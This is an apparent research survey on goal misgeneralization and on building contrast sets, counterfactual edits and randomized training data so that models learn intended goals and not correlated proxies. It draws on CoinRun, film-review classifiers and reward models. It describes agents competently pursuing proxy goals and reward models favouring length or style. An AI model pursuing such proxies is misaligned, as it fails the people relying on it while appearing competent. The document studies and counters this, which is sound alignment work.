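# Contrast sets and minimal pairs for separating intended goals from correlated proxies

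## Why training data can fail to tell a goal from its proxy

A minimal pair is two examples that differ in only one respect. Linguists use minimal pairs to find out which differences of sound change a word's meaning. Machine learning researchers use them to find out, and sometimes to change, what a trained system responds to. They need such pairs because a system learns from a limited range of situations. In those situations, the *intended goal*, which is what the designers want the system to pursue, may coincide with a *proxy*, a feature or goal that can differ from it later. A system that has learned the proxy then earns the same training score as one that has learned the intended goal, and nobody sees the difference until the situations change. Training data that includes examples where the two differ might prevent this, though researchers disagree about what such data should look like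 and how well it works.

### The CoinRun experiment

The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents to play it by reinforcement learning, a method in which a system tries actions and shifts towards those that bring reward. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, which also ended the episode. A program generated training levels with widely varied terrain, but in every one the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

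During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agents learned to reach it reliably. Langosco and colleagues then moved the coin to a random spot within reach. The agents still navigated the level competently, but they generally ran past the coin to the right-hand end. The coin had some influence, since the agents missed it less often than the researchers estimated they would if they could not see it, but the habit of going right was much stronger. Varying the training levels had not helped because the coin's position stayed the same.

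### What counts as goal misgeneralization

This failure is called *goal misgeneralization*. A system stays competent in new situations but pursues a proxy, even though its training reward was correct. The new situations are *out-of-distribution*, meaning they come from a different range than the training data.

Langosco and colleagues define what it means for a neural network to pursue a goal by comparing two explanations of a trajectory τ, the record of one episode. The first is that an agent with some reward function R produced it. Averaging the trajectory's probability over many candidate reward functions, weighted by a prior, gives p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · p(R). The second is that a fixed policy (a rule for choosing actions) with no goal produced it, and a similar sum over policies gives p_device(τ). A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its test reward is low and p_agent exceeds p_device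 on average. In a small grid world, a policy that walked to where the goal used to be had a 0.9999 probability of being an agent under this test, while a policy that got stuck when its starting point moved had a probability of 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the definition doesn't specify what counts as low reward.

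*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a looser definition that covers any learning system, but it requires that the model be capable of the intended goal in the new setting, meaning that a little further tuning would get it to do the task. Otherwise the failure is a lack of skill. In one demonstration, an agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order by following an expert bot. When the researchers flipped its view vertically, it got stuck in one place and did nothing coherent, which is incompetence. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully around the obstacles and collected repeated penalties, even though it could observe them. Its skill led to a lower score than standing still or acting at random, which would usually have earned 0 or 1.

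A wrongly specified reward is a different problem from goal misgeneralization, and we can distinguish them by the agent's score on its training reward. An agent that exploits a badly written reward scores well on it, whereas the CoinRun agent scored poorly on its training reward as soon as the coin moved. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction in the *International AI Safety Report* and use the coin to illustrate goal misgeneralization. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that one system can have both faults. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls a specification incorrect when designers reward the wrong thing and underspecified when several goals fit the training data equally well.

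### Four cells, two of them empty

A small table shows what "underspecified" means for CoinRun. It classifies each spot in a level by whether it has a coin and whether it is at the right-hand end.

| | Right-hand end | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Coin | In training: reward 10 | Never in training: would bring 10 |
| No coin | Never in training: would bring 0 | In training: reward 0 |

In every training level the coin was at the end, so judging an attempt by "get the coin" or by "go right" gave the same result. A million more such levels would not distinguish the two goals.

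One example from an empty cell separates the two goals, but it may still leave more than one possible rule. Suppose the reward depends only on these two features. Four rules fit the training data: reward for a coin, reward for the right-hand end, reward only for both together, and reward for either. An example that rewards reaching a coin in the middle of the level rules out "right-hand end" and "both together". Ruling out "either" takes an example where the agent reaches a right-hand end without a coin and gets no reward. A level with a moved coin covers both empty cells, since an agent that runs past the coin reaches an end without one.

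*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) states the general case. It calls a training environment ambiguous between two goals if the same policies are optimal for both under every set of conditions available for training. Suppose an environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and another goal that diverges badly from it elsewhere, and the training method may return any agent that is optimal in training. The paper proves that the method may then return an agent that pursues the wrong goal. The assumption that any optimal agent may be returned is a strong one, because real training methods favor some optimal agents over others. But if the data are ambiguous, any assurance that the agent will pursue the intended goal has to come from that bias.

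In CoinRun, the agents learned proxies for the coin, and two parts of the same agent learned different ones. These parts are an actor that picks the moves and a critic that estimates how much reward is still to come. Langosco and colleagues in effect tested the critic on all four cells (coin or no coin, end of the level or elsewhere), using 950 images. Its estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the actor carried on through it in all 114 cases, although the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall. So "the right" and "the end wall" were separate proxies, the first learned by the actor and the second by the critic. A table that included both would need eight cells, of which training still filled two. Every further feature that coincides with the coin doubles the number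 of cells.

The two cells that training filled are not a minimal pair, because both the coin and the position change between them. Minimal pairs come in two kinds. In a *contrast pair*, the edit changes the correct answer. For example, removing the coin while keeping the position at the right-hand end lowers the reward from 10 to 0. A learner that goes by position values both cases the same, so it gets one of them wrong. In an *invariance pair*, the edit leaves the correct answer unchanged. For example, the reward stays at 10 when the coin is moved. Contrast pairs run down a column of the table, and invariance pairs run along a row.

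*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea from pairs to groups. A *contrast set* is a group of small edits to one test example, most of which change the correct answer. The formal definition is any sample of inputs within a small distance of the original, together with their correct answers, though in practice experts judge the distance by eye. One set starts from two photographs and a true sentence about two similarly coloured chow dogs, face to face. Changing "dogs" to "cats", "two" to "three" or "similarly" to "differently" makes the sentence false. A model counts as consistent on the set only if it gets every member right. Gardner and colleagues distinguish contrast sets from adversarial examples, in which the edit changes the model's answer but not the correct one, so the original and edited inputs form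 an invariance pair that the model fails.

### Colour or shape

Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a proxy instead of the intended goal when the proxy relies on simpler features or brings more frequent feedback. This could explain the CoinRun result, since a direction may be easier to learn than an object. But they also ran a test in which position could not help. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, then tested it in mazes that held a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. Excluding cases where the agent had to cross the line to reach the gem, it went for the gem 89% of the time (n = 102).

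Whether that was a mistake depends on what the designers wanted, which could not be determined from the training data. The data contained no yellow object of another shape and no line of another colour, so the learner's *inductive bias*, its built-in leaning towards some solutions over others, determined whether it followed colour or shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents to test whether agents favour colour or shape when both identify the goal during training. Shrinking the image for the agent had hidden line objects about half the time and gems only about a fifth of the time, so the researchers built a simpler maze without that flaw. Most agents trained to reach a yellow line still preferred a yellow gem to a red line. When the line was green instead, many agents chose it and others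 still chose the gem, although the agents differed only in their random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the training levels. The researchers' explanation is that yellow combines the image's red and green channels, so an agent can learn to detect a yellow line through either channel, and one that relies on red gets little from a green line. On this account, much of the apparent choice between colour and shape was a by-product of how the image encodes colour. The account is incomplete, since a regression meant to confirm it explained only 56% of the variation between agents, less than the researchers had expected.

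Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite bias, with shape guiding agents' choices more strongly than colour. They trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, some on one object and some on two in succession, and tested each on 276 pairs of objects. A single score per object for each agent predicted which of two objects the agent would favour in about 90% of held-out pairs, even though the agents had never met two objects at once in training. Agents trained on two objects in succession kept some preference for features of the first. Each agent had only one random seed, so the study cannot show how much chance contributed. Even so, the maze experiments together give designers little reason to expect that an agent's bias will favour the intended goal.

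An agent can also learn a proxy when the training data contain some evidence against it. In another of the games that Langosco and colleagues adapted, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, never for picking up keys, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though half the keys were useless. Something similar may happen in language models. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), goal-like objects that served no purpose in the task systematically influenced an agent in a grid world. The suggested cause, still a conjecture, is that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games.

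### The proposed remedies and the questions between them

Minimal pairs are much older than this problem. "Pat" and "bat" differ by one sound and mean different things, so the difference between *p* and *b* matters in English. Gardner and colleagues cite the linguist Kenneth Pike's 1946 work for the term. In AI the best-known descendants are Winograd schemas, which Hector Levesque proposed in 2011 as a test of common sense. *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, by Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, gives the sentence behind the name: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Replace "feared" with "advocated", and "they" refers to the demonstrators instead of the councilmen. A system that always picks the councilmen gets one of the two wrong. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, by Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), recounts that by 2019 language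 models with extra training on such problems scored above 90%.

Researchers hold four views on how to fill the empty cells in training. The first is to edit only what should change the answer. Adding these edited examples to the training data with their new correct labels produces *counterfactually augmented data*. The second is to vary whatever should not matter, for example by placing the coins at random in some levels. *Domain randomization* does this for whole environments by drawing their irrelevant features from a fixed distribution, and *consistency training* does it for language models by training them to respond to a prompt with an irrelevant cue as they do to the prompt without it. The third is to have an algorithm search for *distinguishing situations*, in which pursuing the proxy gives a worse result by the intended goal. The search often uses *regret*, the gap between what a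 policy achieves in a situation and the best achievable there. The fourth is that examples alone will always leave some goals that fit equally well, so a model should also learn the reason behind the examples.

Advocates of these views disagree about three questions. The first is how much data separating the goal from its proxy is enough, which may depend on a feature's *extractability*, meaning how easily it can be read out of the model's internal representation. The second is whether models learn the intended feature from such data or only the particular edits they were shown. The third is what to do when nobody knows the proxy. This is especially hard for *reward models*, which learn from human or AI preferences to score responses. Those scores are then used to train another model, so a proxy in the scores can pass into every model trained on them. Even in CoinRun, a game with one coin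 and one direction of travel, researchers needed a permeable wall to discover that the actor and the critic had learned different proxies.

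## The case for changing only what should change the answer

Deleting the coin from a CoinRun level gives a pair of levels, one with the coin and one without. A critic that relies on position, the end wall, or some pattern of pixels that no human would think to name will get one of the two wrong, so nobody needs to find out which of these cues the critic is using.

The main attraction of contrast pairs is that they work even against proxies that nobody has named. Write an example as (c, s), where c is the intended feature and s is everything else about it. The edit changes c to c′, leaves s alone and flips the correct answer. Any rule that depends only on s gives both versions the same answer, so when there are two possible answers it gets exactly one of the pair right. On a dataset made up entirely of such pairs, it scores 50%, however complicated it is. This holds whatever s contains, so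 the editors need to know the intended feature but don't need a list of possible proxies.

For an agent that chooses actions, the edited level must also contain something better to do than the agent's old behavior, as it does when the coin is moved. If the coin is deleted, nothing earns a reward, so running to the right-hand end does no worse than standing still. Deleting the coin would correct the critic, which predicts reward, but wouldn't train the actor to behave differently. The main tests of contrast pairs have used systems that classify or score, where this difficulty doesn't arise.

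### Six film reviews

A toy dataset shows how the proxies cancel out. Three film reviews are the training data for a classifier meant to tell praise from criticism, and an editor flips each review's verdict.

| Original | Verdict | Edited copy | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A great romance, set in my home town. | Positive | A dull romance, set in my home town. | Negative |
| A great romance, set in Paris. | Positive | A dull romance, set in Paris. | Negative |
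| A dull horror film, from a script by two brothers. | Negative | A great horror film, from a script by two brothers. | Positive |

In the three originals, "great" goes with a positive verdict and "dull" with a negative one. But a classifier that relied on "romance" and "horror" would also score 100%, and so would one that called a review negative whenever it contained "script". Adding the edited copies makes "romance" appear twice with each verdict, and "horror" and "script" once with each, so only "great" and "dull" still predict the verdict. The edits remove the correlation with "script" even if the editor never noticed it.

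A classifier trained only on the edited copies would learn the original bias backwards, because every romance among them gets a negative verdict. The two biases cancel only because there are as many copies as originals. Suppose editors supply copies for a fraction q of the originals, and a proxy is right about every original and wrong about every copy. Its overall accuracy is then 1/(1 + q), which is 50% when q = 1 but 91% when q = 0.1.

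Real datasets contain far more of these words than anyone would list. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, looked for them in SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for *natural language inference*, the task of judging whether one sentence (the premise) makes another (the hypothesis) true, false or neither. They model a biased writer as someone who discards an example with probability r whenever a certain word appears with an answer that feels wrong for it. If there are two possible answers, the word then appears with the other answer in 1/(2 − r) of its examples, which is half when r = 0 and two thirds when r = 0.5. Collecting more data from the same writers doesn't change that share.

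Their statistical test covered all 28,000 words in SNLI's vocabulary and found that a very large number appeared with one answer more often than chance would explain. Some were as ordinary as "for", "to", "there" and "near", which a designer listing likely proxies would be unlikely to think of first. Models had learned these associations. Given a single word and nothing else, a model trained on SNLI put 8 to 15 percentage points more probability on the associated answer for the most biased words than for the least biased.

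### What paid editors achieved

In *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) tried the method with human editors hired through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Each editor had to reverse the verdict of a film review. The revised review had to match the new verdict, stay coherent, and contain no unnecessary changes. The argument depends on the last requirement, because it keeps the word "horror" in a review of a horror film when the verdict changes from negative to positive.

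Editors changed ratings (3 stars became 8), swapped adjectives, and added quotation marks to turn praise into sarcasm. When two people edited the same review, the positions they changed overlapped by only 25.5% on average, and by 16.2% for the longest reviews. So many different small edits can flip a review's sentiment, and each editor supplies only one of them.

Editors spent about five minutes revising each review and earned $0.65 for it. The whole study, including a second dataset of sentence pairs, cost $10,778.14. The researchers rejected about 2% of the revised reviews. The final set had 1,707 original reviews for training, 245 for tuning and 488 for testing, each with one revised copy.

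A recurrent network, which reads text word by word, was trained on the 1,707 originals and classified 79.3% of the original test reviews correctly, but only 55.7% of their revised versions, not far above chance. Training only on revisions reversed the gap, with 89.1% accuracy on revisions and 62.5% on originals. Training on both raised accuracy to 81.7% on originals and 92.0% on revisions.

Doubling the number of reviews might explain part of that gain, so the study trained other models on 3,400 originals. It also added the 1,700 revisions to a much larger set of originals. The table gives accuracy on revised reviews for four kinds of model. Naive Bayes is a simple word-counting method, and BERT is a language model already trained on a large body of general text.

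| Training reviews | Linear classifier | Naive Bayes | Recurrent network | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,400 originals | 54.3% | 48.2% | 59.6% | 86.1% |
| 1,700 originals and 1,700 revisions | 87.3% | 91.2% | 92.0% | 95.1% |
| 19,000 originals | 60.9% | 42.8% | 68.0% | 88.3% |
| 19,000 originals and 1,700 revisions | 76.2% | 48.4% | 79.5% | 93.9% |

More originals helped very little, and they hurt naive Bayes. The bottom row also fits the arithmetic of partial editing. With 1,700 revised copies for 19,000 originals, q is about 0.09, and a proxy that agreed perfectly with the verdict in the originals would still be right 92% of the time. So naive Bayes gained almost nothing from the revisions, and the linear classifier did worse than it had with a balanced dataset one-sixth the size. BERT did almost equally well with either dataset. It had also lost much less than the other models to begin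 with, perhaps because its pretraining data included plenty of text in which the proxies failed.

When trained on the original reviews, the linear classifier treated "romantic", "will", "my" and "has" as signs of a good review, and "horror", "script", "your" and "minutes" as signs of a bad one. Editors had left these words alone, so they stopped predicting the verdict in the combined data. The researchers also deleted the edited passages from the training reviews, which left text that fitted either verdict. Three simpler models trained on this remaining text still predicted the verdicts of test reviews correctly 58% to 60% of the time. The remaining text therefore did contain proxies, but these models predicted poorly from them alone.

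The 92.0% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the revised test reviews came from the same pool of editors, following the same instructions, as the revised training reviews. A model could therefore score well partly because it had adapted to edited text, and BERT distinguished originals from revisions 77.3% of the time. Text from other sources is a fairer test. On Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and tweets, models trained on the balanced mixture beat models trained on the same number of originals in 14 of 15 comparisons. BERT's advantage was between 3.6 and 5.1 points.

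For natural language inference, editors changed either the premise or the hypothesis so that a different answer became correct. In one example, the premise said that some students were in a lecture hall, and the original hypothesis said that they were indoors, which was true. An editor made the hypothesis false by changing it to say that they were on the soccer field. Other workers checked the edited pairs, and the researchers discarded about 9%. The remaining edited pairs and their originals made a training set of 8,300 pairs. The researchers compared training on this set with training on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs and on the full 500,000. All three rows are for BERT.

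| Training pairs | Ordinary test pairs | Revised premises | Revised hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,300 originals | 77.8% | 44.6% | 66.1% |
| 8,300 originals and revisions | 73.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% |
| 500,000 originals | 90.4% | 54.3% | 74.3% |

BERT scored ten points higher on revised premises when trained on the mixture of 8,300 pairs than when trained on a dataset sixty times that size. But it scored five points lower on revised hypotheses and seventeen points lower on ordinary pairs. The edited data evidently taught BERT something that a larger volume of data did not, but a classifier trained only on the mixture would be much worse for everyday use.

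Revised premises were hard for the other models because an SNLI hypothesis is often enough to predict the answer by itself. A recurrent network trained on only the hypotheses from all 500,000 pairs could not judge how the two sentences were related, yet it labeled 69.0% of ordinary test pairs correctly. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 34.7%. In the mixed data, the same hypothesis appears with three different premises and three different answers, which makes it a much weaker proxy for the answer. A network trained on only the hypotheses from that data scored 44.0%.

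### Why a classifier uses genre at all

Opinions settle the verdict of a review, so it is odd that a classifier should give any weight to genre. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain it with a linear model. A hidden common cause z affects both the intended feature x₁ and the proxy x₂, but only x₁ affects the answer y:

x₁ = bz + u₁, x₂ = cz + u₂, y = ax₁ + u₃

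Here a, b and c are constants and the u terms are independent random noise. A regression of y on both features gives the right weights, a for x₁ and 0 for x₂. Now suppose the learner observes x₁ only with added noise of variance v. If the three constants and all the other variances equal 1, the formulas in the paper reduce to a weight of 3/(3 + 2v) on the intended feature and v/(3 + 2v) on the proxy. These weights are 0.6 and 0.2 when v = 1, and they approach 0 and 0.5 as v grows without limit. The proxy gains weight because it carries information about the part of x₁ that the noise hides.

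The paper argues that training a network on a limited sample of film reviews has an effect similar to adding noise, because the network learns only imprecisely what counts as praise. An edit sets x₁ by hand, which breaks its link with z. The proxy then has no correlation with x₁ or y, and its weight is 0 for every value of v. The argument for contrast pairs is therefore stronger than the toy dataset suggests, since they should remove the proxy's influence even when the intended feature is hard to detect, which is when a learner would otherwise rely on the proxy most.

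The model also predicts what should happen with real text. If the passages that editors changed correspond to x₁, then replacing them with random words in the training data should make a classifier rely more on proxies and hurt it most on unfamiliar reviews. Replacing the rest of the text should do much less harm on those reviews. The researchers tested both changes. When they replaced the edited passages and retrained, a linear classifier lost about 11 points on IMDb reviews, the kind it had trained on, and 28.7 on Yelp reviews. When they replaced the rest, it lost about 10 points on IMDb and gained 1.5 on Yelp.

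BERT fit the prediction less well. Scrambling the edited passages lowered its Yelp score by 31.4 points, and scrambling the other passages lowered it by 13.6, so the unedited text helped it somewhat even on unfamiliar reviews. For natural language inference, the gap was wide in the expected direction, but the researchers had kept only sentence pairs with at least ten marked words. Many of those pairs had more marked words than unmarked ones, so scrambling the same percentage of each removed unequal amounts of text. The researchers call the analysis speculative and say that tidy linear variables differ from messy documents.

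The follow-up also repeated the comparison on other review sites after balancing the test sets, which had previously held unequal numbers of positive and negative reviews. Models trained on the mixture still scored higher than models trained on the same number of originals in all twelve comparisons, but some leads shrank. On Amazon reviews, the lead for naive Bayes fell from 15.7 points to 4.3.

Human editors were hard to replace at the time. Passages that an attention-based network or a saliency method marked as important did not behave like those people had marked. Four programs for reversing a text's sentiment also did worse than human editors. On Amazon reviews, BERT reached 83.3% with human revisions, 80.0% with the same number of unedited originals and at most 78.4% with the automatic revisions. An edit that damages the text or fails to reverse the sentiment violates the argument's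 one condition, that only the intended feature changes.

### Contrast sets as tests

Around the same time, Gardner and colleagues proposed contrast sets for testing rather than training, because a model could learn new shortcuts from the edits themselves. They reasoned that nobody can fill all the gaps in a dataset, but it is possible to fill in a small region around one test example. They call this region, together with its correct answers, the *local decision boundary*. A contrast set checks whether a model changes its answer in the right places within that region.

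Consistency reveals reliance on a proxy more clearly than accuracy does. When there are two possible answers, a rule that ignores the edited feature gets exactly one member of each contrast pair right, so its accuracy is 50% and its consistency is zero.

Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten datasets, including film reviews, reading comprehension, the order of events in a story, and statements about photographs. Researchers who knew each dataset well wrote the edits, which took one to three minutes each for most datasets. The models, all at or near the state of the art at the time, scored between 4.6 and 25.7 points lower on the edited examples than on the originals. The largest drop, from 79.9 to 54.2, was on DROP, a reading test that requires arithmetic. On film reviews, BERT fell from 93.8% to 84.2% and was consistent on 77.8% of the sets. To check whether the edited examples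 were simply harder, the researchers took four of the tests themselves, and none of them was tested on their own edits. Their scores fell by between 0.4 and 6.8 points.

The most telling result came from a parser that scored 95.7% on a standard benchmark but was consistent on only 17.3% of contrast sets that changed which word a prepositional phrase modifies. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", for example, the last phrase modifies "talks", but if it is replaced by "with great urgency", the new phrase modifies "demanded". The parser had learned which word "with" usually attaches to, and almost never changed its answer when the rest of the phrase changed. An ordinary test set would probably not have revealed this, because any particular combination of verb, noun and preposition is rare.

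Those models are long out of date, and we can infer little about current systems from their scores, but the logic of the test has not changed. A model that fails a contrast set has the boundary wrong near that example, but one that passes may still have it wrong a short distance away, because annotators can't label every nearby input. Gardner and colleagues therefore write that contrast sets "only have negative predictive power". For example, a classifier that looks only for "great" and "dull" is consistent on all three pairs of toy reviews, but it would take "a great waste of an evening" for praise. Experiments on augmented data have found that some models do learn just the edited words.

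Training on contrast sets also raises the problem of the backwards bias. *Competency Problems* applied its test for biased words to the edits that Gardner's team wrote for two of the ten datasets. The edits to film reviews always flipped the verdict, and on their own they contained about as many biased words as the originals. The edits to BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, flipped the answer 43% of the time for the median word, and almost no word remained biased.

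Gardner, Merrill and colleagues prove why this happens in a simplified setting. Suppose 80% of the reviews containing some word are positive, and editors leave that word in place. If they flip every verdict, 20% of the edited reviews with that word are positive. If they flip half, the share is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20%, or 50%. So edited data that will be used without its originals should mix edits that change the answer with edits that don't. The proof assumes that the choice of words to edit is independent of whether the answer flips. The researchers say no human editor could achieve this, and offer the result as a guideline for monitoring edits.

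### When the learned object is a goal

This report uses film reviews and sentence pairs as substitutes for its main concern, systems that learn what to pursue. A reward model is the clearest case, because its scores are used to train another model. It learns from pairs of answers to the same question, one preferred to the other, and scores them so that the probability of preferring answer 1 is σ(Δ), where Δ is the first score minus the second and σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Preferred answers tend to be longer and better formatted, so a reward model can learn to give higher scores for length and formatting.

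Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, describe Crome, a method that uses a language model to edit answers without anyone naming a proxy at any stage. Given a question such as why the sky is blue, the language model first lists the attributes that make an answer to it good, such as accuracy, relevance and clarity. It then rewrites an existing answer to change one of them, keeping the rest as unchanged as possible. For example, it might make a good answer less accurate by blaming the colour on reflections from the sea, or make a muddled one clearer. Crome pairs each rewrite with the original answer and treats the better of the two as preferred.

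A rewrite of this kind rarely changes just one thing. A clearer answer is often longer, so training on the pair may reward length as well as clarity. Crome addresses this by also placing the same two answers under an unrelated question, such as how to boil an egg. Neither answer is relevant to that question, so the pair is labeled a tie and the longer answer gets no credit for its length. Crome does the same with the original preference pairs, which covers differences in style that the rewrites did not change.

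Before training, Crome discards the added pairs that an ordinary reward model already judges correctly and with confidence. The remaining ones join the original data. For a preferred answer the penalty is the usual −log σ(Δ), which falls as the preferred answer pulls ahead. For a tie it is

−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

which is smallest, at about 0.69, when the two scores are equal, and rises to about 1.13 when they differ by 2 in either direction.

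A reward model could satisfy every tied pair by ignoring length in off-topic answers, yet still reward length in on-topic ones. Only the rewrites can rule this out, by including on-topic answers that are long and bad. Whether they do depends on how often the language model makes an answer worse without shortening it.

Crome still did well on benchmarks. On RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with known preferences, a reward model built on Gemma-2-9B (an open model from Google) scored 81.2% with ordinary training, 82.5% with RRM (an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons), and 87.8% with Crome. Most of the improvement over RRM came from safety, where accuracy rose from 74.7% to 87.1%, and reasoning, where it rose from 87.3% to 94.4%. Crome's average was higher than RRM's in all six combinations of three base models and two types of reward model, but its score on ordinary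 chat was slightly lower in five of them. Perhaps language models are better at identifying what makes an answer safe or correct than what makes it good conversation.

A second benchmark, reWordBench, paraphrases such pairs or adds irrelevant text to them, without changing their meaning. Crome did better than RRM on 21 of the 23 transformations. But its accuracy was still 19.8% lower than on the unaltered pairs, compared with a 21.5% drop for RRM, so most of the fragility remained. Srivastava and colleagues also used the reward models to pick the best of 32 answers to each question. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred Crome's choice 44.8% of the time and the ordinary model's 21.9% of the time, and called the rest ties.

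Reward models trained on the rewrites without any ties did worse than every version that included some form of tie. In theory, rewrites that change only what matters should have been enough. The paper proves that with ideal edits, the error in the learned reward depends on the number of spurious attributes only through a term of the form √(log(k + ℓ)/m), where k is the number of attributes that matter, ℓ is the number that don't, and m is the number of edited examples. Going from a thousand spurious attributes to a million raises that term by only about 40%. This is another form of the argument about unnamed proxies. But the proof assumes that changing an attribute that matters never changes one that doesn't, which fails when, for example, making an answer clearer also makes it longer. The ties presumably helped because real edits are imperfect in this way.

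Small edits can also be used to train a language model without a reward model. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues had a stronger model, GPT-4 Turbo, lightly revise answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The revision became the preferred answer and the original the rejected one. For comparison, they had GPT-4 Turbo answer the same questions from scratch. GPT-4 Turbo therefore wrote the preferred answers in both datasets, and the main difference was how much changed besides the quality of the answer.

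With 32,000 pairs and the same training objective, the revisions raised Llama's score on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions, by up to 7.65 points from 41.45. The fresh answers lowered it by at least 1.70. Pairs of Llama's own answers, ranked by GPT-4 Turbo, raised it by up to 4.65. Each figure is the best of 18 checkpoints from one training run, and the average gain from the revisions was 2.93. But on a later version of the benchmark, the revisions' lead over the ranked pairs shrank to 0.6 points. With DPO, a more common training objective, the ranked pairs did better than the revisions on the earlier version.

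These revisions were also far from minimal. GPT-4 Turbo was told to improve clarity, correctness and engagement together, and the average revision differed from its original by 1,108 single-character edits. The two versions shared 43% of their vocabulary, compared with 24% for the fresh answers. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' study therefore supports the idea that fewer irrelevant differences make a clearer lesson, but it doesn't test what happens when just one feature changes.

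### Separating the features inside the model

Editing costs money and edits go wrong, so some researchers have looked for ways to get the same result from unedited data. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, present CausalRM, which splits a reward model's internal representation of an answer into two parts and computes the reward from only one, the "causal" part. A second predictor learns to predict people's preferences from the other part, and training adjusts the representation to make that predictor fail, so that whatever helps to predict preferences moves into the causal part. Another component reconstructs the full representation from both parts, which keeps the model from discarding information.

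To test it, the researchers planted a proxy by adding the opening "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers in a dialogue dataset and 20% of the rejected ones. They tested reward models on pairs in which the phrase appeared at random. An ordinary reward model lost 11.4 points of accuracy compared with one trained on clean data, and CausalRM lost 1.7. On mathematics, CausalRM's scores also varied much less with answer length than those of the other reward models.

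However, the planted phrase was an imperfect proxy. It appeared in one in five rejected answers and was missing from one in five preferred answers, so the data already contained evidence against it. If it had appeared in every preferred answer and no rejected one, it would have predicted preferences perfectly, and nothing in the training objective would have kept it out of the causal part. Yang and colleagues' method reorganizes information already in the data, whereas an editor adds examples that were missing. When the proxy and the goal always coincide in the data, separating them requires either those missing examples or an assumption about what a proxy looks like.

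Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) make such an assumption in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*. They assume that style is unrelated to the question, so whatever in an answer reveals the question must reflect what the user wanted. They try to reconstruct a representation of the question from the answer, and they give the reward model credit for preferring answers that make this easy. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.2% to 86.8%. The assumption fails for dangerous requests, where a good refusal may reveal less about the question than a harmful reply does, so they remove the credit when it disagrees too strongly with the human preference.

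Edits can also measure how much a reward model still depends on style. *DynaCF* (2026) rewrites the preferred answer to remove surface features such as formatting, wordiness and stock phrases, and leaves the question and the rejected answer unchanged. It then records how much the gap between the two scores changes and whether the preference reverses. These are invariance pairs, and somebody has to decide in advance which features count as surface. When *DynaCF* finds no valid rewrite for an answer, it sets that answer's sensitivity to zero, the same value it would give to a reward model that ignored style completely.

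## The case for varying what should not matter

If the coin in CoinRun had appeared all over the level during training, running to the right would have earned much less reward, and the agents would have had to learn something about coins. Nobody would have needed to edit levels by hand, because the program that generated the terrain could also have randomized the coin's position.

The second view is that designers should let the suspected proxy vary freely while the goal stays fixed. In the notation used for contrast pairs, where c is the intended feature and s is everything else, designers change s to s′ and keep both c and the correct answer. If s is independent of c across the training data, a rule that uses only s does no better than guessing. Varying s also takes little effort, since shuffling or moving something takes a line of code, whereas an editor needed five minutes to reverse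 a film review. Crome uses tied pairs on the same principle to stop reward models from favoring length.

Unlike an editor of contrast pairs, a designer who varies what doesn't matter must either suspect the proxy or vary so many things that the proxy happens to be among them. Invariance pairs also can't teach a goal on their own, because a system that gives the same answer to every input passes all of them. They have to be used with a reward or a set of labels that depends on c.

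### Random coins and wandering cheese

Domain randomization applies this idea by changing an environment's irrelevant features in every episode, with enough variation that the real environment is one more unfamiliar variation. An early success came in robotics. According to the essay *Broadening the training set for alignment*, the CAD2RL project of 2016 trained a system for indoor flight in simulated rooms, and varying the colours and textures of the walls, the lighting and the furniture greatly helped it to cope with real rooms.

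To find out how much the coin's position needed to vary, Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the coin placed randomly in different percentages of levels. They counted it as a capability failure when an agent died or got stuck, and as goal misgeneralization when it missed a randomly placed coin and went on to the end of the level. Random placement in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and higher percentages reduced it further.

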